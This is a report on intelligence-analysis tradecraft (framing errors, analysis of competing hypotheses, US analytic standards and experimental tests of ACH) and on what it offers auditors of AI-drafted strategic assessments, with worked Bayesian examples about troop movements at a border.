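# Lessons from intelligence analysis for auditing AI-written strategic assessments

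## What a strategic assessment is, how its framing goes wrong, and the checks analysts use

A strategic assessment is a written judgement, for someone who must make a decision, about what an actor or situation is, why it is that way, and what may follow. A government may ask its intelligence service why a neighbour is moving troops, or whether an ally's ruling party will last the year. *AI and Expertise*, a September 2026 essay by Martin, a counterintelligence analyst using a pen name, describes this work as delegation, in which decision-makers rely on a service that can look where they cannot, both to gather information and to interpret it. They are therefore badly placed to check the assessment, because if they could compare it with the world themselves, they would have little need for it.

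AI systems have begun to draft strategic assessments, and somebody has to audit their work. In this report, an "AI analyst" is an AI system that drafts all or most of an assessment. Intelligence services have spent decades building checks on their own analysts. Many of these checks are meant to catch an analyst who reasons well inside a frame that leaves out the true explanation.

### Framing errors

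In February 2004 the CIA's head of analysis compared the job to doing a thousand-piece jigsaw with two hundred pieces, and added that "you do not get to see the lid of the box". The remark appears in *Continuous Learning in the DI* (2004), a CIA review of how the agency's analysts worked. With no finished picture to guide them, analysts have to decide which question the evidence bears on, what to take for granted and which explanations are possible. They make a framing error when they address the wrong question, leave an assumption unexamined or overlook a possible explanation.

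An invented case shows the differences. A country moves three divisions to its border, and the neighboring government asks its analysts whether the country will invade before winter.

The troops may be there to force a concession in a dispute over river water. If so, the analysts can give a correct, well-argued no and still leave their minister unprepared for the ultimatum that arrives a week later, because they were answering the wrong question.

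Or the analysts may assume that the neighbour's president controls the army, and so search the president's speeches for signs of intent. If the generals are acting alone, every inference from the speeches fails, even if the speeches are authentic and the analysts read them carefully. Assumptions like this often come from mirror imaging. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a study by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organisation RAND, defines this as the inclination to expect foreign leaders to behave much as one's own would.

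The hypothesis set is the list of explanations or outcomes that the analysts consider. Suppose it contains only an exercise and an invasion, but the president actually fears a coup and wants these divisions far from the capital. Some of the available reports suggested this. The units had left most of their ammunition behind, and the security police had detained two of their colonels. The coup explanation is then an omitted hypothesis, meaning a plausible explanation, supportable from the available evidence, that the assessment does not consider. The explanation must be supportable because analysts can't fairly be blamed for missing one for which they had no evidence.

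These errors overlap in practice. An analyst who never doubts the president's hold on the army will probably never think of a coup, so the unexamined assumption keeps the list short.

Two other failures look similar but need different remedies. Confirmation bias is the habit of favouring evidence for a view already held. An analyst who believes in the exercise and dismisses a newly built field hospital as a training prop has listed both explanations but weighs them unfairly. The other failure is relying on a false fact, such as mistaking inflatable tanks in a satellite photograph for real ones. Fairer weighing reduces confirmation bias and better sources correct false facts, but an analyst who had perfect sources and weighed them impartially could still fail to list a coup as a possible explanation.

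Analysts use the term diagnosticity for how far a piece of evidence separates hypotheses. One can express it as the ratio P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂), the probability of seeing the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is. If a field hospital would appear in 80 per cent of invasions and 20 per cent of exercises, the ratio is four, so seeing one favours invasion. Tents would appear in nearly all of both, so they barely help to distinguish them. But the ratio compares only hypotheses that somebody has listed. Missing ammunition looks like strong evidence for an exercise when invasion is the only alternative listed, but it fits the coup just as well.

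### Where the checks came from

Many of the techniques analysts use today go back to Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who wrote about why capable analysts misread evidence. The foreword to his *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which the CIA published in 1999, describes how analysts interpret new information through models they already hold. Its eighth chapter explains the analysis of competing hypotheses, the best known of the techniques described below.

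Jack Davis's introduction to Heuer's book describes a broader effort at the CIA alongside Heuer's own work. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the agency's analytic directorate in the 1990s, wanted open standards for telling whether analysts had thought critically. He had the directorate's performance tracked and ordered workshops for managers on "linchpin" analysis, named for the assumptions that hold an argument together. Nearly all of the directorate's managers and analysts took a course called Tradecraft 2000 in 1996 and 1997.

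Congress made good analytic practice a legal requirement after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. The Iraq estimate had led to several post-mortems, which are official or scholarly inquiries into why an assessment was wrong. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created the post of Director of National Intelligence and made the director responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct alternative analysis where appropriate. Alternative analysis develops or defends explanations other than the prevailing one. The director's office, ODNI, first set common analytic standards in 2007 and revised them in January 2015, according to ODNI's *Objectivity*.

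CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a 45-page manual, covers twelve of the techniques. An earlier edition existed by March 2008, when the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's analytic service, issued a companion volume, DIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008). The CIA manual opens with what it calls the "mind-set" challenge: foreign affairs are complex, the information is incomplete and ambiguous, and the human mind has limits.

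### The techniques

A structured analytic technique is a written, step-by-step procedure that makes an analyst's reasoning visible and open to challenge. The CIA manual groups its twelve techniques into three families. Analysts use diagnostic techniques to make assumptions and logic explicit, contrarian techniques to challenge current thinking, and imaginative techniques to find new perspectives and scenarios.

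The key assumptions check is the simplest of the diagnostic techniques. The analyst lists what must be true for a judgement to hold and asks how each item could be false. In the border case, the list would include the president's control of the army, and a colleague might ask how recent the evidence for it is.

Analysts using the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) score each piece of evidence against every listed hypothesis and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Artner and colleagues' definition includes identifying "a complete set of alternative hypotheses", which is a difficult first step.

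Indicators are observable events that analysts list in advance and review at intervals so that they notice slow changes. For an invasion, the list might include blood supplies moving toward the front and reservists receiving call-up papers. In the remaining diagnostic technique, the quality of information check, analysts review how complete and sound their sources are. This check addresses factual errors more than framing errors.

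Contrarian techniques include devil's advocacy, which means assigning someone to argue against the prevailing view whether or not they believe their own argument. Marchio (2023), in *Analytical Tradecraft*, traces the name to a church office that Pope Sixtus V created in the late sixteenth century, and describes how American agencies tried to set up their own devil's advocacy programme after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war.

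In competitive analysis, managers give the same question and evidence to two teams, often called Team A and Team B, that work separately. Readers can then see where the conclusions differ and which assumptions explain the difference. Two teams from the same office may share a key assumption, which comparing their conclusions would not reveal.

Two more contrarian techniques begin from an event that most analysts think unlikely. In high-impact/low-probability analysis, the team examines what might cause the event and what would follow from it. In "what if?" analysis, the team assumes the event has already happened and works backwards to explain how. Either technique could lead the team to consider a coup in the border case, if somebody picked the coup as the unlikely event.

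The imaginative techniques are the ones most directly meant to lengthen the list. Structured brainstorming is a group discussion that holds off criticism until the ideas are out, and teams often use it to begin work on a hard subject. Outside-in thinking starts from broad forces, such as food prices or a change in an alliance, and works inward to the problem. Red team analysis has people reason as the adversary would, with the adversary's fears and habits, which directly counters mirror imaging. In alternative futures analysis, a group builds several distinct scenarios by combining the most uncertain forces at work.

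Most of the twelve checks deal with assumptions or the set of hypotheses. None is mainly about the reader's question, though outside-in thinking comes fairly close. The manual is therefore less useful to an analyst whose minister has asked the wrong question than to one who has overlooked an explanation.

### What Directive 203 requires

Tradecraft standards are the written criteria for judging US intelligence reports. Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets nine of them and also requires analysis to be objective, independent of political consideration, timely and based on all available sources. Most of the nine concern qualities any careful editor would look for: properly described sources, clear argument, relevance to the reader, an account of what has changed since earlier papers, accuracy, and useful graphics.

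One standard governs uncertainty. Analysts who state a likelihood must choose from fixed terms:

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

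Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a term for likelihood, because readers easily confuse the two. Likelihood refers to the event, while confidence refers to the basis for the judgement.

Two of the standards apply directly to framing. The first requires analysts to keep intelligence information separate from assumptions and judgements. ODNI defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument", and asks analysts to state them openly when they are the linchpin of an argument (MacEachin's term) or bridge a key gap in the information. They should also explain what follows if an assumption proves wrong.

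The other is the "analysis of alternatives". Analysts should "identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses", especially when uncertainty is high, the subject is complex, or an unlikely event would have serious consequences. They should discuss each alternative's assumptions, likelihood or implications for the United States, and name indicators that, if observed, would make it more or less likely.

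Every agency must run a programme that reviews its papers against these standards, and ODNI runs its own review across all agencies and reports the findings to Congress. But the directive has no test of completeness, so a reviewer can judge the alternatives a paper includes but has no list of those it should have included. Experts at the *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020) made the related point that the directive specifies what characteristics analysis should have but not how to do it.

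### AI analysts at the CIA

SCSP and ASPI's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint report by an American and an Australian policy institute, found that managers of analysis had banned generative AI or confined it to narrow jobs such as summarising documents. One tool the CIA adopted, OSIRIS, is similarly narrow. It summarises open-source material and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*.

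The position had changed by 9 April 2026, when the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a public speech that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He also announced AI "coworkers" that will help analysts draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, but he said the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Within a decade, officers are to manage teams of AI agents. These details come from Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. The coworkers should be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026).

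It is unclear how much can be concluded from the first report. Semafor describes it as written with no human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, calls it "fully autonomous". Neither Semafor nor Defense One gives its subject. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026) attributes it to the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs human sources. That attribution rests on a single blog, but if it is right, the document may have been a write-up of collected information rather than a strategic assessment. The plan for the coworkers matters more to an auditor because key judgements are the core of an assessment.

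Later announcements have been about organisation and pace. SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026) reported on 1 July that the CIA had restructured its technology and acquisition offices around AI and other new technologies. The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, said that no approach to new technology is free of risk and that the CIA has to move fast, according to DiMolfetta's *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (2026). In March, ODNI was already drafting a framework and standards to speed adoption, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026). There is no separate AI rule for slanted or badly framed analysis, because ODNI's *ICD 505*, the directive on AI, refers analytic bias back to Directive 203. AI-written drafts therefore have to meet the same criteria as human-written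 ones, and under Ellis's plan AI may do some of the checking against those criteria.

### Why an omission is harder to see than a mistake

A reviewer can catch a mistake by comparing the sentence with its source. An omitted hypothesis is harder to catch because there is no sentence to check, so the reviewer has to think of it unprompted while reading a text that draws attention to other explanations.

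The border paper says that an exercise is likely, at 70 per cent, and an invasion unlikely, at 30 per cent. Both terms are correct under Directive 203, and the figures add up to 100. The draft also cites sources for every fact, states an assumption, and includes an alternative and a list of indicators. But it implicitly gives the coup a probability of zero, which nobody has argued for, and no check of the paper's consistency will reveal this.

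Human drafts sometimes reveal such a gap. An analyst who cannot account for the missing ammunition may write a clumsy paragraph about it or bury it in a footnote, which an experienced editor will question. A language model can write a smooth transition over the same gap, and software that edits for clarity can smooth a human's clumsy paragraph too. *Judgment Under Tempo*, a September 2026 essay by Edmondson, a senior US naval intelligence analyst, argues more broadly that platforms that reward speed and legibility can wear down judgement, and that the pressures "rarely manifest as immediate error". The essay draws on professional experience rather than measurement, but its argument is consistent with how omissions can go unnoticed at first.

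Even before AI, the finished paper was a poor record of the analysis behind it. The alternative hypotheses that an analyst entertained "do not travel with the document", as The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* puts it. The article suggests that AI could help, since well-designed tools could log each step of the work for others to search and audit. Such a log would also expose a fault peculiar to drafting in stages. An AI system may raise the coup in its intermediate notes and then drop it from the final text, which is called candidate compression below. An auditor who has the notes can find the dropped hypothesis by comparing them with the final text, rather than having to think of the coup independently.

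## How the analysis of competing hypotheses works and why it cannot supply a missing hypothesis

An auditor looking for an omitted hypothesis is likely to try analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) first, because its purpose is to compare explanations. Heuer sets out its eight steps in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book. *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (Niemoczynski, 2025), an article on the CIA's website, describes his work as still widely influential.

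Heuer thought most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right, look for evidence that supports it and stop once they have some, and he wanted to break that habit. They nearly always find some, because most of the evidence for a favourite explanation also fits its rivals. Few people can weigh every report against five hypotheses in their heads, so in ACH analysts write the comparison down.

### Heuer's eight steps

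In step 1, the analysts list the hypotheses. Heuer tells them to brainstorm with colleagues from different backgrounds and to screen the list only afterward. He distinguishes a disproved hypothesis, which has evidence against it, from an unproven one, which has no evidence for it. He wants unproven hypotheses kept, because analysts who drop one also stop looking for evidence that would support it. His main example is deception. An adversary who deceives well leaves few traces, so finding none proves little. He sets no correct number of hypotheses, but thinks more than seven may be unmanageable.

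In step 2, the analysts list evidence and arguments, including their own assumptions about how the other government behaves. For each hypothesis, they ask what they should expect to see, or not see, if it were true. They also list expected evidence that is missing, since the preparations an army has not made may matter more than those it has.

Analysts build the matrix in step 3, which Heuer considers perhaps the most important step. Each column is a hypothesis and each row is an item of evidence. The analysts work across one row at a time, marking the item as consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis.

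In step 4, analysts revise the matrix. They reword hypotheses, merge any that they cannot tell apart using the evidence, and consider whether to add others. They move evidence that has the same mark in every column to a separate list because it has no diagnostic value.

In step 5, analysts read down the columns and try to reject hypotheses. The hypothesis with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely. Pluses count for much less, because anyone can compile a long list of evidence that fits almost any reasonable hypothesis. Heuer calls this ranking rough and adds, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision."

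In step 6, the analysts ask what would follow if the few items of evidence that decide the ranking were wrong, misleading or planted. In step 7, they report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, including the ones they reject. In the final step, step 8, they list indicators that would show the situation taking a different course. Listing these in advance makes them harder to explain away when they appear.

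The analyst can add hypotheses in steps 1 and 4, but the instruction in both steps amounts to "think of more". Heuer knew this was the weak point. He cites 1980 research showing that people are "rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities", and says an analyst who never generates the correct hypothesis will not get the correct answer. His remedy is the group discussion in step 1.

### A worked case

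In another invented border case, a state moves two brigades to its border and its foreign ministry announces an exercise. Analysts in the neighbouring country list three hypotheses: an exercise, a coercive signal (a show of force meant to extract a concession) and an attack. They then receive a reliable report that the army has issued live ammunition to the brigades and cancelled leave. Their matrix might look like this, with a double minus for strong inconsistency.

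| Evidence | Exercise | Coercive signal | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two brigades move to the border | + | + | + |
| The foreign ministry announces an exercise | + | + | + |
| The army issues live ammunition and cancels leave | −− | − | + |

The top two rows don't help the analysts choose between the hypotheses, since a government planning an attack would also announce an exercise, so the analysts set those rows aside in step 4. Attack then ranks first because it has no minuses on the remaining row, while the coercive signal has one and the exercise has two.

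Bayes' theorem is the rule in probability theory for revising beliefs when new evidence arrives. It needs a prior for each hypothesis, meaning its probability before the evidence, and a likelihood, meaning the probability of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis is true. The revised probability, or posterior, is

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ [P(Hⱼ) × P(E | Hⱼ)]

To use it, the analysts multiply each prior by its likelihood, then divide each product by the sum of the products. Suppose that after learning of the move and the announcement, but before the ammunition report, they thought an exercise was 60 per cent likely, a coercive signal 30 per cent and an attack 10 per cent.

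| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 26% |
| Coercive signal | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 39% |
| Attack | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 35% |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.23 | 100% |

The coercive signal is now the most likely of the three hypotheses. Attack explains the report best, but it began as the least likely, and the report is not strong enough evidence to make up the whole difference. If all three had been equally likely at the start, the ranking in the matrix would have been correct and attack would have finished at 67 per cent.

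So far this is a modest disagreement about the order of the hypotheses. But miners in the border province have been on strike for a month, and the police have lost control of two towns. The analysts had seen reports of this and filed them under domestic politics. The brigades may be there for a crackdown at home. We can give this fourth hypothesis a prior of 0.2 and a likelihood of 0.7, because troops sent against a hostile population might well be issued live ammunition and have their leave cancelled. The other three priors each fall by a fifth so that all four sum to 1.

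| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 0.48 | 0.1 | 0.048 | 15% |
| Coercive signal | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.072 | 22% |
| Attack | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.064 | 20% |
| Crackdown at home | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.140 | 43% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.324 | 100% |

The leading explanation is now one the analysts had not listed. With three hypotheses, they would have told their minister there was a 74 per cent chance that the move was a threat to their own country or an attack on it. With four, the figure is 42 per cent. A minister might mobilise at 74 per cent but wait at 42. The result doesn't depend much on the choice of 0.2, because with these likelihoods the crackdown leads whenever its prior is above about 11 per cent.

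### Why the matrix gave no warning

Adding the crackdown left the three original hypotheses in the same proportions to one another. The coercive signal is still one and a half times as likely as the exercise. The three-way calculation correctly gave the probability of each hypothesis on the assumption that one of the three was true. After the ammunition report, the probability that this assumption held was only 57 per cent, and a calculation limited to those three hypotheses could not have produced that figure.

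An analyst may suspect that a hypothesis is missing from the matrix when the evidence fits every column badly, but one false hypothesis that fits well is enough to hide the absence of the true one. If all three hypotheses here had collected minuses, an analyst in step 4 might well have wondered what was missing. But attack explains both the ammunition and the cancelled leave well, so no cell looks odd.

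The strike never got into the matrix, which made matters worse. In step 2, analysts collect evidence by asking what each listed hypothesis would lead them to expect, and none of the three would have led them to expect trouble in mining towns. If an analyst had entered the strike anyway, it would probably have received the same mark in every column, and in step 4 the analysts would have moved it to the separate list of evidence with no diagnostic value. The sensitivity test in step 6 would not have helped either, because the analysts would have rechecked the ammunition report and found that it was true.

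Heuer makes a larger claim for the technique in his own example. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, after the US intelligence community had reported no indication that it would do so in the near term. If analysts had used ACH, Heuer writes, one of the hypotheses "would certainly have been" that India was planning a test and concealing the preparations. The basis for that certainty is unclear. His chapter reminds analysts about deception more than once, so a careful reader might have listed the hypothesis, and his rule about unproven hypotheses would then have kept it on the list. But those reminders cover one explanation that Heuer already knew analysts tended to neglect. The chapter has no similar reminder about crackdowns, and nobody could write one for every explanation that a future team might overlook.

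Analysts could instead add a fourth column headed "other". This would help to some extent, because the probabilities of the three named hypotheses would no longer add up to 100 per cent, and the minister would learn that the analysts were unsure their list was complete. A team could also agree to reopen the list whenever new evidence fitted the named hypotheses badly.

The cells in the "other" column are hard to fill in. The likelihood of live ammunition under "other" is an average over everything "other" might contain, weighted by how probable each possibility is, and the analysts don't know what it contains. If the column has a prior of 0.2, a guessed likelihood of 0.1 gives a posterior of 10 per cent, while a guess of 0.8 gives 47 per cent. To be cautious, they might use 0.23, the average for the three named hypotheses, but then the posterior stays at 20 per cent and they learn nothing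 from the report about whether their list is complete. They could justify a figure near 0.7 only if they had already thought of the crackdown.

Hardly any report is inconsistent with "something else", so an "other" column would collect almost no minuses. Under ACH's counting rule, it would therefore tend to rank first as evidence built up against the named hypotheses. Analysts could not name indicators for it in step 8, and a minister could not plan for it. Including the column is a useful way to admit ignorance, but somebody still has to work out which hypotheses belong in it.

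### Objections to counting inconsistencies

ACH would have theoretical problems even with a complete list of hypotheses. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, point out that its rule for combining evidence departs from Bayes' theorem in some conditions, such as when the priors are far from equal. This matters in warning work because the events that governments most want warning of are usually rare, and an analyst who ignores priors will tend to rank such events too high, as the first matrix did with attack. In Dhami and colleagues' experiment, 3 of the 25 analysts using ACH took account of the base rates they had been given, compared with 13 of the 25 working without it.

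Step 2 lets analysts enter background knowledge as evidence, so they could add a row noting that this state holds exercises on the border every autumn and has not attacked anyone in forty years. That would help, but the row would count as a minus or two against attack whether the prior odds were three to one or three hundred to one.

Marking evidence only as consistent or inconsistent also hides how diagnostic it is. Suppose a report would appear in 90 per cent of attacks and 50 per cent of exercises. Most analysts would mark it consistent with both. Five such reports, if independent of one another, favour attack by 1.8⁵, or nearly 19 to 1. In the matrix, all five appear to have no diagnostic value, so an analyst following step 4 might delete them. Heuer saw part of this problem. He says a plus or minus cannot capture degrees of inconsistency, and he allows analysts to write in each cell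 the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Analysts who do this have all the likelihoods that Bayes' theorem requires, so they can add priors and calculate each hypothesis's probability instead of counting minuses.

The preference for minuses rests on an analogy with science, where, according to Heuer, researchers proceed by eliminating hypotheses. One black swan refutes the universal claim that all swans are white, but one inconsistent report seldom rules out an explanation of why two brigades moved last week. In the worked case, the exercise hypothesis has the worst column in the matrix. But armies sometimes issue live ammunition for exercises, so after the report the hypothesis still has a 26 per cent chance of being true, assuming one of the three listed explanations is correct.

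Another difficulty is dependent evidence, meaning items that share a cause or a source. The worked case puts the ammunition and the cancelled leave in one row because a single order could have produced both. Suppose the analysts had used two rows and given each the likelihoods 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. The minuses against the exercise and the coercive signal would have doubled. Anyone who multiplied the likelihoods as if the two items were independent would have raised attack from 35 to 66 per cent without learning anything new. Users of Bayes' theorem can make this mistake as easily as users of ACH. But they can correct it within the theorem by estimating how probable the cancelled leave is under each hypothesis given the ammunition, a probability that an ACH matrix has no cell to record. If the same order always produces both, that probability is close to 1 under every hypothesis, and the second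 item changes nothing.

Dhami and colleagues also complain that ACH is vague about how to choose hypotheses and about what makes evidence consistent with one. The vagueness about consistency matters in the worked case, where the probability of the ammunition report given an attack is 80 per cent, but the probability of an attack given the report is 35 per cent. An analyst who takes "consistent" to refer to the first probability will enter a plus, while a colleague who takes it to refer to the second may enter a minus. Heuer's wording for numerical cells shows that he meant the first, but analysts using plain marks can easily confuse the two.

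### Whether a check on one bias creates its opposite

In 2018 Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock published a broader criticism of structured techniques. They questioned whether the techniques improve analysis when there are no reliable measures of overcorrection, according to a notice from the University of Texas at Austin, which gave Chang and Berdini a student prize for the paper.

Many biases have an opposite. An analyst can be too confident or not confident enough, and can cling to a first impression or abandon it too quickly. Training that warns against only one bias in such a pair may push everybody towards the other. Whether that improves their judgement depends on where they started and how far they moved, and intelligence services have rarely measured either.

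Heuer's own account leaves ACH open to this objection. He reports that the procedure commonly leads analysts to assign more probability to the alternatives and to become less sure of what they thought they knew. He considers this more realistic, and for an overconfident analyst it would be. But suppose the events a team calls 70 per cent likely happen 85 per cent of the time. If the team lowers its estimates for such events to 60 per cent after using ACH, its forecasts get worse while its members feel they have become more careful. This could happen in practice, because Mandel and Barnes found in 2014 that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident.

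Chang and colleagues also argue that dividing a problem into cells may add random error. A matrix with twelve rows and four columns requires 48 separate judgements. Although the finished grid looks standardised, two analysts, or one analyst on different days, may fill it in differently.

The overcorrection argument is weaker against using ACH to add hypotheses. Too long a list takes time and may scatter attention. But in the worked case, even a team already hesitant about its three explanations (exercise, signal and attack) would have needed the fourth, a crackdown, and could not have found it by adjusting its confidence in the other three.

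### The defence of ACH as a discipline

Defenders of ACH can accept much of the mathematical criticism and reply that critics are wrongly judging it as a way to calculate the answer. Heuer says that no procedure guarantees a correct answer, and that the matrix should reflect the analyst's judgement rather than determine it. The matrix does leave an audit trail, so two analysts who reach different conclusions about the brigades can find the cell they disagree on and argue about that.

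Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, makes a similar case for structured techniques in general. He values them mainly for making reasoning better, more transparent and easier to defend, even if the gains in accuracy are modest or vary with the context. A structured assessment leaves a record that others can review and revise as events develop, and he cites the formal reviews of intelligence products in the UK Cabinet Office as an example. Analysts need such feedback to become more accurate.

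This is a fair answer to the complaint that ACH is a poor substitute for Bayes' theorem. It is a less convincing reason to leave the technique untested, because the claim that discipline improves analysis is still a claim about results. Gustafson's claim that the discipline reduces the risk of catastrophic misjudgement could be tested. When colleagues in an online discussion in 2010 suggested testing ACH experimentally, Heuer was reluctant and asked whether common sense was not enough to show that it generally helped. By 2024 researchers had published seven articles describing six experiments on the technique. Together, the results suggest that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgement and may even harm it, although parts of it may be useful. On that evidence, a service would have trouble justifying a requirement that every analyst use it.

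Transparency does help a reviewer look for omitted hypotheses. A ten-page essay on the border might scatter the three explanations among paragraphs on logistics and regional history, and a reviewer might never notice that there were only three. A matrix lists them as column headings, so a reviewer who knows about the mining towns can quickly see that no heading covers them, though that knowledge has to come from outside the matrix.

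## Experiments on weighing evidence with structured techniques

Several research teams have tested whether people weigh evidence better when they use ACH. In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers gave participants the possible explanations and asked which was most likely. The results are therefore evidence about confirmation bias and accuracy, but much weaker evidence about whether people omit hypotheses. They matter to auditors, who may have to decide how much more to trust an assessment when its author, human or AI, has filled in an ACH matrix.

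### The explosion on the USS Iowa

By 2004 only one experiment had tested ACH's effectiveness. Folker (2000), in *Intelligence analysis in theater joint intelligence centers*, gave intelligence analysts two problems, and ACH helped them find the correct answer to one but not the other. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, pointed out that both problems had fewer than twenty items of evidence. Analysts often face far more, so Cheikes's team at MITRE, an American research corporation, built a test case with more evidence. Lehner and colleagues republished the study in 2008, and most later writers cite that version.

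Twenty-four employees, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, took part by email. They had to judge what caused the April 1989 gun turret explosion on the battleship USS Iowa, which investigators have never conclusively explained. The researchers offered three possible causes: a crewman rammed the powder bags in too hard, static electricity ignited the powder, or the gun captain planted a device. Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds of 15, and after each round they divided 100 points among the three causes. Twelve participants rated each item in an ACH matrix as they read, while the other twelve filled in the matrix only at the end.

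The researchers ordered the evidence to mislead participants at first. The first two rounds favoured the ramming and the planted device, but later rounds brought evidence against both, and by the end static electricity fit the evidence best. Ramming still finished with the highest average share in both groups. Static electricity's average share rose from 23 points to 32 with ACH and slipped from 30 to 29 without it, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

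To measure confirmation bias, the researchers correlated each person's confidence in a cause with how strongly that person rated the next round's evidence for it. Participants gave higher ratings to evidence that supported the cause they already favoured, but they hardly ever treated evidence against a cause as evidence for it. ACH seemed to help only people with no experience of analysis. Among them, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among the former analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

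The encouraging half of that result comes from twelve people, seven of whom used ACH. Each person gave nine pairs of ratings, and the researchers treated the pairs as separate observations in their test, which makes the finding look stronger than it is. They also couldn't measure accuracy, because nobody knows what caused the explosion.

ACH did change how people misread neutral evidence. Without it, 61 of 78 misreadings favoured the hypothesis in question, compared with 53 of 101 with it. The errors were more evenly balanced with ACH, but there were no fewer of them.

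### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The experiment by Dhami and colleagues, in which few ACH users took account of base rates, used a task with a known correct answer. The participants were fifty British analysts on a training course, with an average of 14 months' experience. Half had just completed a half-day of ACH training and had to follow the method's eight steps. The other half worked however they liked and received the training afterwards.

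Analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. Acanda made up 5 per cent of the population, Bango 20, Conda 30 and Dengo 45. The analysts knew what percentage of each tribe had each of twelve attributes, such as speaking a certain language or having a job, and which of these attributes the captive had. If the attributes are independent of one another within each tribe, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 46 per cent for Conda, 31 for Dengo, 15 for Bango and 8 for Acanda.

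The tribes' sizes are essential here. Dividing each final probability by the tribe's share of the population shows how well the attributes fit that tribe, and gives about 1.6 for Acanda and 1.5 for Conda. Someone who ignored the population figures would have had no good reason to prefer Conda to Acanda, which is one-sixth its size.

| Measure | With ACH | Without a set technique |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all twelve items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
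| Took account of diagnosticity | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Applied their scoring rule consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Ranked all four tribes correctly | 1 of 25 | 2 of 16 |

The denominators vary because the researchers could not score every answer on every measure. ACH users were more thorough on several tasks that are part of the technique, but they chose the right tribe no more often. A random guess had a one-in-four chance of being right.

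Only 5 of the 25 ACH users followed Heuer's rule of counting just the inconsistent evidence. Nineteen added up the evidence on both sides, as most of the untrained group did. The experiment therefore arguably tested ACH as analysts use it rather than as Heuer designed it, but that is the relevant test for a service deciding whether to train its staff in the technique. Dhami and colleagues point out that the British defence ministry's manual also teaches a different method under the same name, in which analysts score how likely each item of evidence would be under a hypothesis and add up the scores.

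The analysts also filled in a questionnaire that asked for the probability that the man belonged to each of the four tribes. The results appeared in a separate article in 2018. Each analyst's four figures should have added up to 100 per cent, but the total averaged 154 per cent without ACH and 177 per cent with it. When the same people gave probabilities only for whether the man was from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their totals were close to 100 per cent. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. People tend to give a possibility more total probability when it is divided into parts. An auditor who asks for a longer list of hypotheses should therefore expect the probabilities to add up to more.

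The researchers measured error as the average gap between an analyst's four probabilities, yᵢ, and the correct ones, xᵢ:

error = ¼ × Σ |yᵢ − xᵢ|

The average error was 21 percentage points without ACH and 26 with it. The difference was not statistically significant, and its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2 points in ACH's favour to 11 against it. These results make a large benefit on this task unlikely. They are too uncertain to establish that ACH does harm, though the researchers leaned toward that conclusion.

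One result did strongly favour ACH. The analysts rated how useful each attribute was, and the researchers compared those ratings with how much each attribute actually improved the chance of picking the right tribe. The average correlation was 0.68 with ACH and 0.17 without it. Yet ACH users who rated the attributes well were no more accurate than those who rated them badly, whereas among analysts who did not use ACH, better ratings went with smaller errors. Perhaps going through the evidence row by row helps analysts see what matters, but they lose that benefit when they apply the counting rule. The researchers had not predicted this pattern and wanted someone to replicate it. If it is replicated, a service could keep the row-by-row review and replace the counting rule.

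### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

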